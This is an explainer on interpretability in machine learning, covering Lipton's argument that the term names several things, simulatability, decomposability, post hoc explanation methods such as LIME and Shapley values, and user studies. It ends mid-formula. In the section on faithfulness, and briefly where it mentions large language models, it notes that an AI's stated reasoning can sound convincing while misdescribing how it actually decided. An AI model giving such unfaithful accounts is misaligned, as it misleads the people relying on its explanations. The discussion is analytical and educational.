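# Readable models and the interpretation of what they learn: simulatability, human-understandable representations and checks against domain knowledge

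## What a trained model contains and what can be asked of it

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a trained model turns inputs into outputs, what its parts stand for, or what pattern it has picked up from data. Hospitals, lenders and courts use trained models to estimate who will fall ill, repay a loan or reoffend, and scientists use them to look for structure in measurements. People in all these settings may want more than a good prediction, but they want different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) found that papers called models interpretable for diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons, often without defining the term. Sorting out those reasons first requires some idea of what is inside a model.

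### Models as fitted functions

A model is a function that takes measurements as input and returns a prediction. The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training fixes. Each measurement in the input, such as a patient's age, is called a feature. Training, or fitting, means adjusting the parameters until the outputs agree as well as possible with recorded examples. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model can be applied to new cases. Newton's law of gravity is also a model in this sense. It takes two masses and a distance and returns a force, and its one parameter, G, comes from measurement. In the physicists' view, a machine-learned model differs from Newton's law only in size.

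The simplest kind is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a clinic wants to know which patients are likely to need hospital care for influenza this winter, and fits a score to its old records. The weights here are invented:

risk score = 2 × (age in decades) + 3 × (smoker) + 4 × (vaccinated)

The model has three features, and its parameters are 2, 3 and 4. "Smoker" and "vaccinated" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. A vaccinated smoker of 70 scores 14 + 3 + 4 = 21, and the clinic phones everyone who scores 18 or more.

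A decision tree replaces the sum with a sequence of tests. The clinic's tree might first split patients by whether they are over 65, then split the older group by whether they smoke. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction, say a 30% risk for older smokers. Fitting a tree means choosing tests that sort the records into the most uniform groups possible. Practitioners often combine many trees to gain accuracy, but a prediction then no longer follows a single path.

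A generalized additive model keeps the sum but lets each feature contribute through a curve instead of a fixed weight. For the clinic, the contribution of age might stay flat until 60 and climb steeply afterwards. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, give the form of one such model, which other researchers fitted to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features:

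g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed rescaling of it, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is an optional extra term for a pair of features acting together. An analyst can plot each fⱼ as a curve and each fᵢⱼ as a heat map and look at them one at a time, even when the fitting procedure is very complicated. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Explainable Boosting Machines, a modern version of this model that builds its curves in many small steps.

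A neural network chains many small sums together. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple non-linear function and hands the result to the next layer. A toy network for the clinic, again with invented numbers, could have two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, age in decades + 2 × smoker − 6)

h₂ = max(0, 3 × vaccinated − smoker)

output = 2 × h₁ + h₂

For the vaccinated smoker of 70, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 2 and the output is 8. The pair (3, 2) is that patient's latent representation, the values of the two internal variables into which the network compresses its three inputs. Ordinary training doesn't require h₁ or h₂ to match a concept doctors use. Some networks, such as autoencoders, are built mainly to learn these variables. One half of an autoencoder compresses the input into a few numbers, the other half rebuilds the input from them, and training reduces the difference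 between the original and the copy.

People accept networks whose intermediate values have no names because networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that are easier to understand can fit fewer kinds of pattern. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost in practice. In their preprint, Murdoch and colleagues wrote that practitioners "often" choose between a model that predicts well and one that people can describe accurately. In the published article, *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (2019), they changed "often" to "sometimes". Billa and colleagues cite a comparison of generalized additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. Their own benchmark covers 216 tabular datasets, but it compares sixteen interpretable methods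 only with one another, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by avoiding a network.

### Four questions about one score

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) ranks these models on a single scale, giving linear regression five points out of five, decision trees four and neural networks one. The ranking is shaky. Autoencoders get three points in the review's chart but two in its text, and Kruschel and colleagues, using other criteria, put decision trees near the bottom, a result that Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive. The trouble is partly that one number has to cover several questions with unrelated answers. The flu score is small enough that these questions can be examined separately.

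Anyone who can add can compute the model's output in a few seconds. This property is called simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its input and parameters in reasonable time. It depends as much on the model's size as on its type. A linear score with five hundred features requires only multiplication and addition, but nobody would work through it at a patient's bedside.

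Each part of the score also has a meaning. Each feature is a fact the patient could confirm, and the 3 is the number of points that smoking adds when age and vaccination stay the same. If a software supplier replaced the three features with three blends of laboratory readings, labelled A, B and C, the arithmetic would be just as easy, but no one could say what the 3 points for B meant. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and he points out that anonymous or heavily engineered inputs rule this out. A model is readable if a person can simulate it, understand what each part stands for, or both.

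The 4 for vaccination means that vaccinated patients in the clinic's records needed hospital care more often than unvaccinated patients of the same age and smoking habits. A doctor will object, and the explanation is probably that the records have no column for immune deficiency. People with weak immune systems have more reason to get vaccinated and are also more likely to become seriously ill. Lipton uses the same case, noting that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. So the 4 may correctly summarize the clinic's patients, and may even help the score predict, while being wrong as a claim about what vaccines do.

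To find the mistake, someone has to state the pattern and then check it against domain knowledge, meaning what people already know about the subject from theory, experiment or practice. Interpretation consists of these two steps. Reading the score more closely will not reveal the mistake, and Murdoch and colleagues note that the tools of interpretable machine learning cannot tell causal relationships from other ones. A pattern can pass the check and still be false, because existing knowledge has gaps and errors. For the same reason, a weight that looks wrong is occasionally a discovery.

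Whether reading the score helps people do their jobs is a separate question. A nurse making phone calls may need only a list of names, while an auditor checking whether the clinic neglects some group of patients needs the weights. Murdoch and colleagues use the word "relevancy" for insight that serves a particular audience with a particular problem, and note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same genomics model. Finding out whether the formula helps requires observing people doing the task with and without it, not just inspecting it.

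### Explanations made after training

When a model is too big to read, people commonly use a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that is produced after training and need not show how the model computes. One widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Another method assigns each feature a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to the model, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. For images, a saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most.

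The toy network shows the limits of local explanations. Near the smoker of 70, each extra decade of age adds 2 to the output, so a method that examines small changes will show that age matters. For a vaccinated non-smoker of 50, h₁ is zero and stays zero if the patient is a little older, so the same method will show that age has no effect. Each result is correct for that patient, but neither describes the whole network. With LIME, the user also chooses how to alter the input and how to measure closeness, and Gambhir and colleagues warn that these choices can change the explanation significantly.

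Faithfulness, which Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes two definitions that separate it from properties it is easily confused with. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Camburu distinguishes it from being right about the task. For example, an explanation can give excellent medical reasons for a diagnosis that the model reached some other way. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game and a second model describes the first model's internal state in words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its output may sound like a player's reasoning and still misdescribe how the first model chose the move. Gambhir and colleagues raise the same worry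 about the written reasoning steps of large language models.

Perfect faithfulness is rarely achievable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for measuring faithfulness by degrees, because a critic can nearly always find a counterexample to a method that claims to be faithful without qualification. Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness is enough. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that, where the stakes are high, people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. With an interpretable model, the explanation is the computation itself. Wetzel and colleagues reply, in effect, that no good explanation is faithful to every aspect of a system, and that scientists can learn from an imperfect substitute if they investigate it properly. These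 positions can both be right, because the consequences of error differ. A physicist who gets a wrong hint from a saliency map can run another experiment, but a defendant whose risk score came with a wrong explanation may have no comparable way to discover the error.

### Conflicting vocabulary

Papers define "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" differently, so a definition from one can mislead a reader of another. Murdoch and colleagues treat explainable, intelligible and transparent machine learning as part of interpretable machine learning. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models designed to be readable by people and "explaining" for methods applied to black boxes. Gambhir and colleagues use interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for its link to domain knowledge. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and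 Technology (NIST), nearly reverses these meanings, using explainability for a system's mechanisms and interpretability for what its output means in context.

Transparency is also used inconsistently. NIST uses it to describe what information about a system is available to the people who deal with it, while Lipton uses it to mean understanding a model's mechanism. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of whole systems and their governance and credits Lipton for this view, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote. The confusion persists. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) still found rival positions in the literature, with some holding that explainability requires interpretability, others that explainable models are interpretable but not always the other way round, and others that the two words are interchangeable.

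The table gives the nearest equivalents in three of these works.

| Term | Lipton | Murdoch and colleagues | Gambhir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | transparent model | model-based interpretability | intrinsic interpretability |
| Simulatability | simulatability | simulatability | part of interpretability |
| Decomposability | decomposability | modularity (a looser notion) | part of interpretability |
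| Interpretation | no single term | interpretation, plus external validation | explainability |
| Post hoc explanation | post-hoc interpretability | post hoc interpretability | post-hoc interpretability or explainability |
| Faithfulness | no separate term | descriptive accuracy | no separate term |
| Usefulness for a task | informativeness | relevancy | intervention planning |

Some of the matches are rough. Modularity, for instance, requires only that a person can make sense of some meaningful portion of the model separately, whereas decomposability requires this of every part. Murdoch and colleagues even changed their definition of interpretable machine learning between two versions of one paper. The preprint defined it as extracting knowledge about relationships in the data, and the published article added relationships "learned by the model". The addition matters whenever a model fits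 badly. If the risk of severe flu is actually constant until age 60, "2 points per decade" accurately describes the clinic's score but not how risk changes with age among its younger patients.

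## Lipton's argument that interpretability is several things

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* grew out of doubts about the popular claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks (networks with many layers) are not. Lipton presented the paper at a machine-learning workshop in 2016, expanded it in 2017 and published a revised version in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in October 2018. Lipton starts from how researchers use the word "interpretability" and concludes that it covers several distinct ideas.

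### An unwritten definition or none

Researchers regularly presented algorithms as interpretable, but few explained what made them so. In the 2018 version, Lipton considers two explanations: either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has bothered to write down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about it have a "quasi-scientific character". He finds that what researchers want from interpretability and how they try to achieve it both vary widely. This would be unlikely if they shared a definition, so he concludes that the term is ill-defined.

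Kodratoff had already called interpretability ill-defined in 1994 and asked for objective definitions, as *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) notes. Researchers still use the word in conflicting ways, but usage may have begun to settle. In 10 of the 15 interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), participants tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. The sample is small, however, and the study's literature review still found no consensus.

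Lipton's argument that interpretability is several things depends on the variety of aims and methods he found in the literature. Showing that the word is ill-defined would not be enough, because an ill-defined word can still refer to a single property. "Tall", for example, has no agreed threshold but always concerns height.

### Why people ask for interpretability

Developers usually score a model using only its predictions and the right answers on examples held back from training. If a hospital sees a good score and still wants an interpretation, it presumably cares about something the score leaves out. Lipton therefore traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the objective used in training and what people want from the model in use. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics,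 so developers can't train the model on it.

The data can also cause a mismatch. An online shop adds products and its customers' tastes change, so last year's records no longer match the current shop. In another of Lipton's examples, basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of images. A classifier could label everything orange as a basketball and still do well on held-out images, because those images also contain no other orange objects. More testing on data from the same source would not expose the error.

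This diagnosis explains many requests for interpretability, though probably not all. Lipton allows that people might feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. The diagnosis also implies that better training objectives would remove some of the need for interpretability. If missing a tumour is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, developers can write that ratio into the objective instead of inspecting the model for signs that it gives missed tumours too little weight. Lipton recommends research on richer objectives of this kind, but doubts they will settle problems such as fairness, where people struggle to define success at all.

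### Five aims

Trust is the vaguest of the aims Lipton found. If it means confidence that a model will predict well, a good enough test score provides it and interpretability adds nothing. It can also mean confidence that the model will serve goals the score omits. A police department might trust a crime forecast to be accurate without trusting it to allow for racial bias in the data. In 2018 Lipton also considered trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on where a model makes mistakes as well as how often. Suppose a model misreads 10 scans in 100. A hospital loses no accuracy by relying on it if radiologists misread the same 10, but has a reason to keep them involved if they read those 10 correctly. The hospital can find out which is true by comparing the model's errors with the radiologists' errors, without looking inside the model.

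Causality matters because researchers often want to find causes, while supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers, finds associations. A regression might show a strong link between smoking and lung cancer, and scientists could then test whether one causes the other. Lipton claims only that interpretation can suggest such hypotheses, since an unobserved factor may cause both variables.

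Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. Developers typically split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so the test score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on, for example, next year's patients. Lipton mentions a pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as lower-risk, presumably because they had received more aggressive treatment. He also mentions image classifiers that fail on pictures altered in ways a person would not notice.

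Lipton's fullest example is the credit score. The American company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and cited interpretability as a reason for the choice. The inputs include the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and their number of late payments. Borrowers can change some of these at will. Someone who owes $2,000 against a credit limit of $4,000 has a debt ratio of 50%. If the bank raises the limit to $8,000, the ratio falls to 25% even though the person owes the same amount.

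Lipton wrote in the 2017 text that such strategies do not fundamentally change a person's ability to repay, but revised this in 2018 to say that they "may" do so. The revised claim is easier to defend, because some ways of raising a score, such as paying on time, are what lenders want. It also weakens the example, which works best if the score improves but the borrower's finances do not. FICO's use of a readable model did not prevent gaming. Readability can work against transferability, because a borrower who knows the inputs and the direction of each weight knows what to change.

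Informativeness is the aim when a model advises a person instead of acting by itself. A diagnostic model might help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works. Sometimes researchers train a model mainly to explore the structure of their data rather than to make predictions.

The workshop paper listed only these four aims, although it used ethics in hiring as an example. Lipton later gave fair and ethical decisions their own heading. Predictions of reoffending already influenced who was released from jail, and an accuracy figure gives little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race. In the 2017 text, Lipton also complained that little research addressed contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision. In 2018 he cut that complaint and a paragraph on the European Union's disputed "right to explanation",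 but he wrote a new opening that discusses some of the same issues. There he notes that a rejected loan applicant may want reasons in order to improve the next application or to contest a false premise in the current one.

### Transparency and post hoc explanation

Lipton divides the proposed solutions into transparency, which is about how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from the model after training. He describes transparency at three levels: simulatability for the whole model, decomposability for its parts, and algorithmic transparency for the training procedure.

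A training procedure is transparent in this sense if people understand how it behaves and can prove that it will find a solution. This is possible for linear models because mathematicians understand their error surface, the shape that appears when one plots the training error for every possible choice of weights. Take a model with a single weight, prediction = w × x, and two records. In one, x is 1 and the outcome is 2. In the other, x is 2 and the outcome is 3. The sum of the squared errors is

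(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 5w² − 16w + 13

This is a parabola with one lowest point, at w = 1.6. A procedure that moves downhill in small enough steps will approach that point from any starting weight. Different records would change the numbers but still produce a parabola, so the guarantee also holds for data nobody has collected yet. Lipton says that training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, which is not quite true. If a dataset records age in both years and decades, the model can shift weight from one column to the other without changing any prediction, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well.

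A tiny network could replace w with two weights in sequence: prediction = b × (a × x). The fit is best whenever a × b = 1.6, for example with a = 1 and b = 1.6, or with a = −2 and b = −0.8. The error surface is also flat at a = b = 0, where the error is 13, so a downhill procedure that starts there never moves. Real networks have many more weights, and they have non-linear units. Lipton wrote that their training methods were powerful in practice but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Such a guarantee might reassure a company that retrains a model automatically on data no one has checked.

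Whether algorithmic transparency should count as interpretability is debatable, because a guarantee about training doesn't help anyone read the resulting model. A linear model with a million anonymous features can have algorithmic transparency and still be hard to read, while a tree with five tests is readable even if a random search produced it. The unique solution can also be misleading. For example, a training procedure that mathematicians understand perfectly could have produced the 4 points for vaccination in the clinic's flu score.

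Post hoc explanations include written accounts, pictures, local approximations and examples. To explain a model's output for a new tumour image by example, a developer can show a doctor the earlier images with the closest latent representations. People also explain their decisions post hoc. Nobody can trace a hiring decision through a manager's brain, and the process behind the decision may differ from the process behind the explanation. Lipton points out that people are therefore interpretable in the post hoc sense even though they are black boxes. This supports his thesis better than the list of aims does, because it shows that the same decision-maker can be interpretable in one sense but not in another.

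### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton argues that linear models are not *strictly* more interpretable than deep networks, so he needs only one sense in which they can do worse. His claim allows that a short linear model with familiar inputs is easy to read, but no one can simulate a very large one. He adds that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete on accuracy, whereas networks can use raw or lightly processed ones. In his view, choosing between them must therefore often mean trading algorithmic transparency, which linear models have, against decomposability.

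His evidence for this trade-off comes from a hospital study, *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, in which Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) predicted 128 diagnoses from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The data covered 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, with many hourly values missing. The researchers compared a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in sequence, with logistic regression. They gave the regression either raw hourly values or hand-designed features, such as the slope of a measurement over time and how often staff recorded it. The table shows their results as AUC, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks a true diagnosis above a false one.

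| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each diagnosis | none | 0.713 |
| Logistic regression | 936 raw features | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 hand-designed features | 0.847 |
| Recurrent network | hourly values and markers for missing ones | 0.873 |

Hand-designed features closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression and the network, so the linear model did need them to come close. It is less clear that the linear model lost decomposability as a result. Lipton and colleagues tried to keep their missing-data features "simple to calculate, intuitive, and task-agnostic". A weight on the slope of a patient's heart rate over the last twelve hours is arguably easier to explain than a weight on the heart rate in the seventh hour. Other features are harder to explain, such as one that peaks when exactly half of a measurement's values are missing.

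The network met only part of the requirement for decomposability, which covers calculations as well as inputs. Its inputs had clear meanings, but it passed them through two layers of 128 memory cells whose values, like h₁ and h₂ in the toy network, need not match any medical concept. The choice was therefore between a model whose inputs take some explaining and one whose intermediate steps no one had explained.

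His conclusion still holds, because the linear model had 1,040 weights for each of 128 diagnoses, more than 133,000 in all, which is too many for anyone to simulate. Lipton also considers networks better for some post hoc explanations, because people can visualize their latent representations or search them for similar cases. He concedes that linear models have a better record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason why this must be true.

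### What a claim has to show

Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the definition, so Lipton asks anyone who claims interpretability to choose one. That is good advice even if all the definitions turn out to share a common core. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which Lipton wrote with Jacob Steinhardt, calls interpretability a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs together many meanings. Two papers that use such a word can appear to be about the same topic when they are about different ones.

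Lipton sets different standards of evidence for transparency and post hoc explanation. He says researchers can show directly that a model is transparent, but a post hoc method needs a stated objective and evidence that it achieves it, because an explanation can be unfaithful to the model. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar point about surrogates, simpler models that imitate the original. A surrogate adds a second correspondence that researchers have to establish before they can rely on the explanation.

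*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible accounts of a network can predict the same behaviour and pass strict causal tests, even though they attribute different algorithms to it. This makes it more important for researchers to state their objective. Any of these accounts might satisfy an engineer who wants to predict or control the network, but a scientist who wants to know which algorithm it runs would still have to find out which account is right.

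Lipton is too generous to transparency. A proof can establish algorithmic transparency, but finding out whether people can simulate a model requires watching them try, and an explanation that is intuitive to a cardiologist may not be intuitive to a patient. Showing that a model is transparent also doesn't show that the transparency is useful. Lipton does warn that a hospital that insists on transparent models to win doctors' trust may give up accuracy that would have improved care.

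Post hoc explanations are most likely to mislead when developers design them to please. Suppose a lender tries several styles of explanation for refused loans and keeps the one that customers rate most highly. Nobody compares the explanations with the model, so the lender can end up choosing a false one because customers like it. Lipton compares this to employers and universities that attribute their decisions to "leadership" or "originality". Journalists and social scientists have argued that such explanations often hide racial or gender discrimination. In 2018 Lipton added that the literature lacked a rigorous standard for correct explanations, and that researchers sometimes just asked people which ones they preferred.

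### Different motives and different concepts

The five aims do not by themselves prove that interpretability is several things, because people can want the same thing for many reasons. Hikers, tax officials and generals all want accurate maps, but accuracy is still one property. The argument has to rest on examples where a model or a person is interpretable in one sense and not in another.

The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) is the complaint of an imaginary researcher who says that doctors will reject a network's diagnosis unless they know the reasons for it. Lipton asks whether a linear model would be interpretable and gives three answers, depending on what the word means. The model is interpretable if the word means simple. It may be interpretable, with the help of a post hoc method, if the word means able to provide a verbal explanation. It is "decidedly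 not" interpretable if the word means explaining the dynamics in the world on which the predictions depend. The flu score's weight for vaccination, for example, does not explain those dynamics.

Lipton says the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker. Conference speakers can't provide a short list of parameters, but they can explain why they submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. He is more favorable to human explanations here than in the earlier paper, and says that dismissing them altogether "tramples on common sense".

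The 2017 paper also stops treating transparency as a special case, because Lipton now wants researchers to say what purpose any form of interpretability serves. Some purposes may be impossible to achieve. For example, no method of interpreting a supervised model will satisfy borrowers who want the software that assesses them to understand what a loan is. He therefore urges researchers to ask doctors, borrowers and others what they want before designing methods for them. His claim that few researchers had done so is based on impression rather than a survey.

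Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a single definition of interpretability is possible. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) supports Lipton's view and calls interpretability "fundamentally pluralistic". Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, propose a single theory. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a single test of whether the user and the model reach matching results from the same inputs.

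Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, say that Lipton and other earlier writers provided no formal way to verify interpretability or design for it. They blame the lack of a formal definition for much of the field's confusion. They also argue that differences between users do not rule out a universal definition of interpretability, because a definition can mention the user. For example, "within reach" has one meaning, even though a shelf within an adult's reach may be out of a child's.

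That is a good reply to the argument from different users, but it doesn't answer Lipton's examples. Barbiero and colleagues found that being able to predict a model's output was not enough. They also require that the model discard irrelevant information, that its variables mean what they mean to the user, and that it have a form the user can reason about. They observe that researchers working on models built from human concepts have given little attention to form, while those in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks, have given less attention to shared meaning. If researchers can achieve one condition without another, these are separate properties, and Lipton's main point stands. Reserving the word "interpretable" for models that meet all four conditions is largely a choice of vocabulary. It is also a narrower use than the one Lipton surveyed, since none of the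 conditions concerns whether training converges.

Lipton leaves some room for a common idea. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* accepts that a suitcase word may reflect an overarching concept and can be useful in ordinary speech or as an aspiration, but warns against using one in technical arguments. The 2018 version of *Mythos* goes further, claiming that researchers must disentangle the different ideas before they can make any progress. Lipton's own asthma example is evidence against this, because the pattern researchers reported in 2015 was a useful warning even though nobody had agreed on what interpretability meant.

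## Simulatability: working out a model's output by hand

Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, the person must be able to go through every calculation that leads to a prediction.

Calculating the clinic's flu score takes six steps: three multiplications, two additions and a comparison of the total with 18. Anyone who does the arithmetic correctly will get the same answer as the computer, even if they know nothing about influenza.

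### Model size and the length of one calculation

A model can be very large even though each prediction takes only a few steps. Lipton therefore suggests there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction.

Decision trees most clearly show the difference between the work needed for one prediction and the size of the whole model. In a full binary tree of depth 10, every case passes through 10 yes-or-no tests. Because each test splits the path in two, the tree contains 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes in total. Each extra level adds one comparison per case but roughly doubles the number of nodes. At depth 20, a case needs 20 comparisons and the tree has more than two million nodes.

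*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A tree's depth limits the complexity of any single prediction, while the number of leaves equals the number of rules in the whole tree. A nurse with one patient has to follow only one path, but an auditor checking whether the tree leads to any group of patients being neglected may have to look at all 1,024 leaves.

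There is no such shortcut for linear models and ordinary neural networks, because each prediction normally uses every parameter. A network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output has 61 parameters, because each hidden unit has 10 weights and a constant (55 in total) and the output has 5 weights and a constant (6). A linear model with 10,000 features has 10,001 parameters, one weight for each feature and a constant.

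The table counts every multiplication, addition and comparison as one step. It allows two seconds per step, the time *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) assumes for a simple mental calculation.

| Model | Size | Steps for one case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 10 | 2,047 nodes | 10 | 20 seconds |
| Network with 5 hidden units | 61 parameters | 115 | about 4 minutes |
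| Linear model with 10,000 features | 10,001 parameters | 20,000 | about 11 hours |

### Whether some kinds of model are simulatable by nature

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since large ones can be less transparent than a compact network. The table supports this, but it compares a tiny network with an enormous linear model. Given the same 10 inputs, a linear model needs 20 steps and the network needs 115. The type of model determines how quickly the work grows with the model's size, but it isn't enough to work out how many steps a particular model requires.

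Researchers still label whole types of model this way. Billa and colleagues list simulatability as the main kind of interpretability for decision trees and for symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit the data. They also use tree size as a proxy for interpretability, which suggests that the label alone is not enough to tell how interpretable a particular tree is. Formulas can also be too large. According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), one with more than roughly 10 or 20 nodes may be hard for people to understand. If variables, constants and operations each count as a node, the flu score has 11.

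*On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) found that most researchers in the related field of equation discovery equate interpretability with sparsity, meaning that an equation has few terms. Sparsity does reduce the work, but a model can also be hard to follow because its form suits the pattern badly. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses the example of a tree that has to learn the boundary y = x. An ordinary tree can only compare one variable at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many if-then rules to represent this boundary. If x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a tree needs at least 198 tests in total to decide in every case whether y is greater than x, while a linear model needs one subtraction. A well-arranged tree would still settle any single case in at most 8 comparisons, so it would be easy to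 simulate if judged by the length of one calculation.

Collections of rules have a different weakness. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods that add up the effects of many short rules. People can read each rule, but several may apply to the same case. Suppose one rule adds 1 point for patients over 50, another adds 2 for those over 60 and a third adds 1 for those over 70. A 75-year-old patient gets 4 points for age, but no single rule contains that total. Other overlapping rules may have opposite effects, in which case none of them shows a feature's overall effect on the model's output.

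### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Counting steps estimates the work, but only an experiment can show whether people succeed at it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests that researchers now use widely. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation, which can be the model itself if it is readable, and has to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output. They allow for variants, such as asking what happens to the output after a given change.

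For the vaccinated smoker of 70, who scores 21, the forward question is whether the clinic will phone. The counterfactual question is what change would take this patient off the list. If the patient didn't smoke, the total would be 18, still high enough for a call. If the patient were unvaccinated, the total would be 17, and the clinic would not phone. A person can answer the forward question by adding up the score once, but has to work backwards or try several changes to answer the counterfactual one.

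In forward simulation, the correct answer is whatever the model predicts, even if the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies this rule to image models that identify birds. A participant who names the bird correctly still fails if the model named a different one. Otherwise, bird experts could score well without knowing anything about the model.

### How well people simulate small models

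In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave both kinds of question to 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a basic addition check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models had two to five inputs, named only by letters, and yes-or-no outputs. The tree was shown as a flow chart. For the other two models, participants worked through the arithmetic on a worksheet.

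After simulating the model on one input, participants saw a slightly altered input and had to give the new output. This time they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. The researchers balanced the questions so that someone guessing would get each task right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Original input | Altered input | Both correct |
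|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The ranking matches the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to follow than networks, but the scores are low. If each person either worked out the answer or tossed a coin, a score of 77% would mean that only 54% worked it out. The same calculation gives 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network. On the altered input, people's performance with the network was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

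Logistic regression was not significantly easier to simulate than the network on the original input, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar. Participants traced a picture for the tree but did arithmetic for the other models, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the model type from the effect of how it was shown.

Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations a computer performs could predict how hard a model is for people. They counted three operations at each test in a tree: reading a value, checking whether the path has ended and choosing a branch. Two more at the end bring the total to 17 for a path of depth 5 and 32 for depth 10. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two models.

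Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. This limit is tentative because the researchers did not test trees or regressions with a similar number of operations, so the failures could be due to something else about networks.

### What makes a model harder to simulate

An operation count treats an addition and a cosine as equally difficult. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, estimated the difficulty of different operations from people's answers. They generated 1,000 random formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them in an online survey. Some questions asked for a formula's output or graph, and others asked how the formula behaved as one variable changed, for example whether it stayed within bounds.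 The survey drew 334 responses, with eight answers each, from university departments, Reddit and Twitter.

The researchers grouped formulas with the same features and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence. They then fitted a linear model to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

interpretability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

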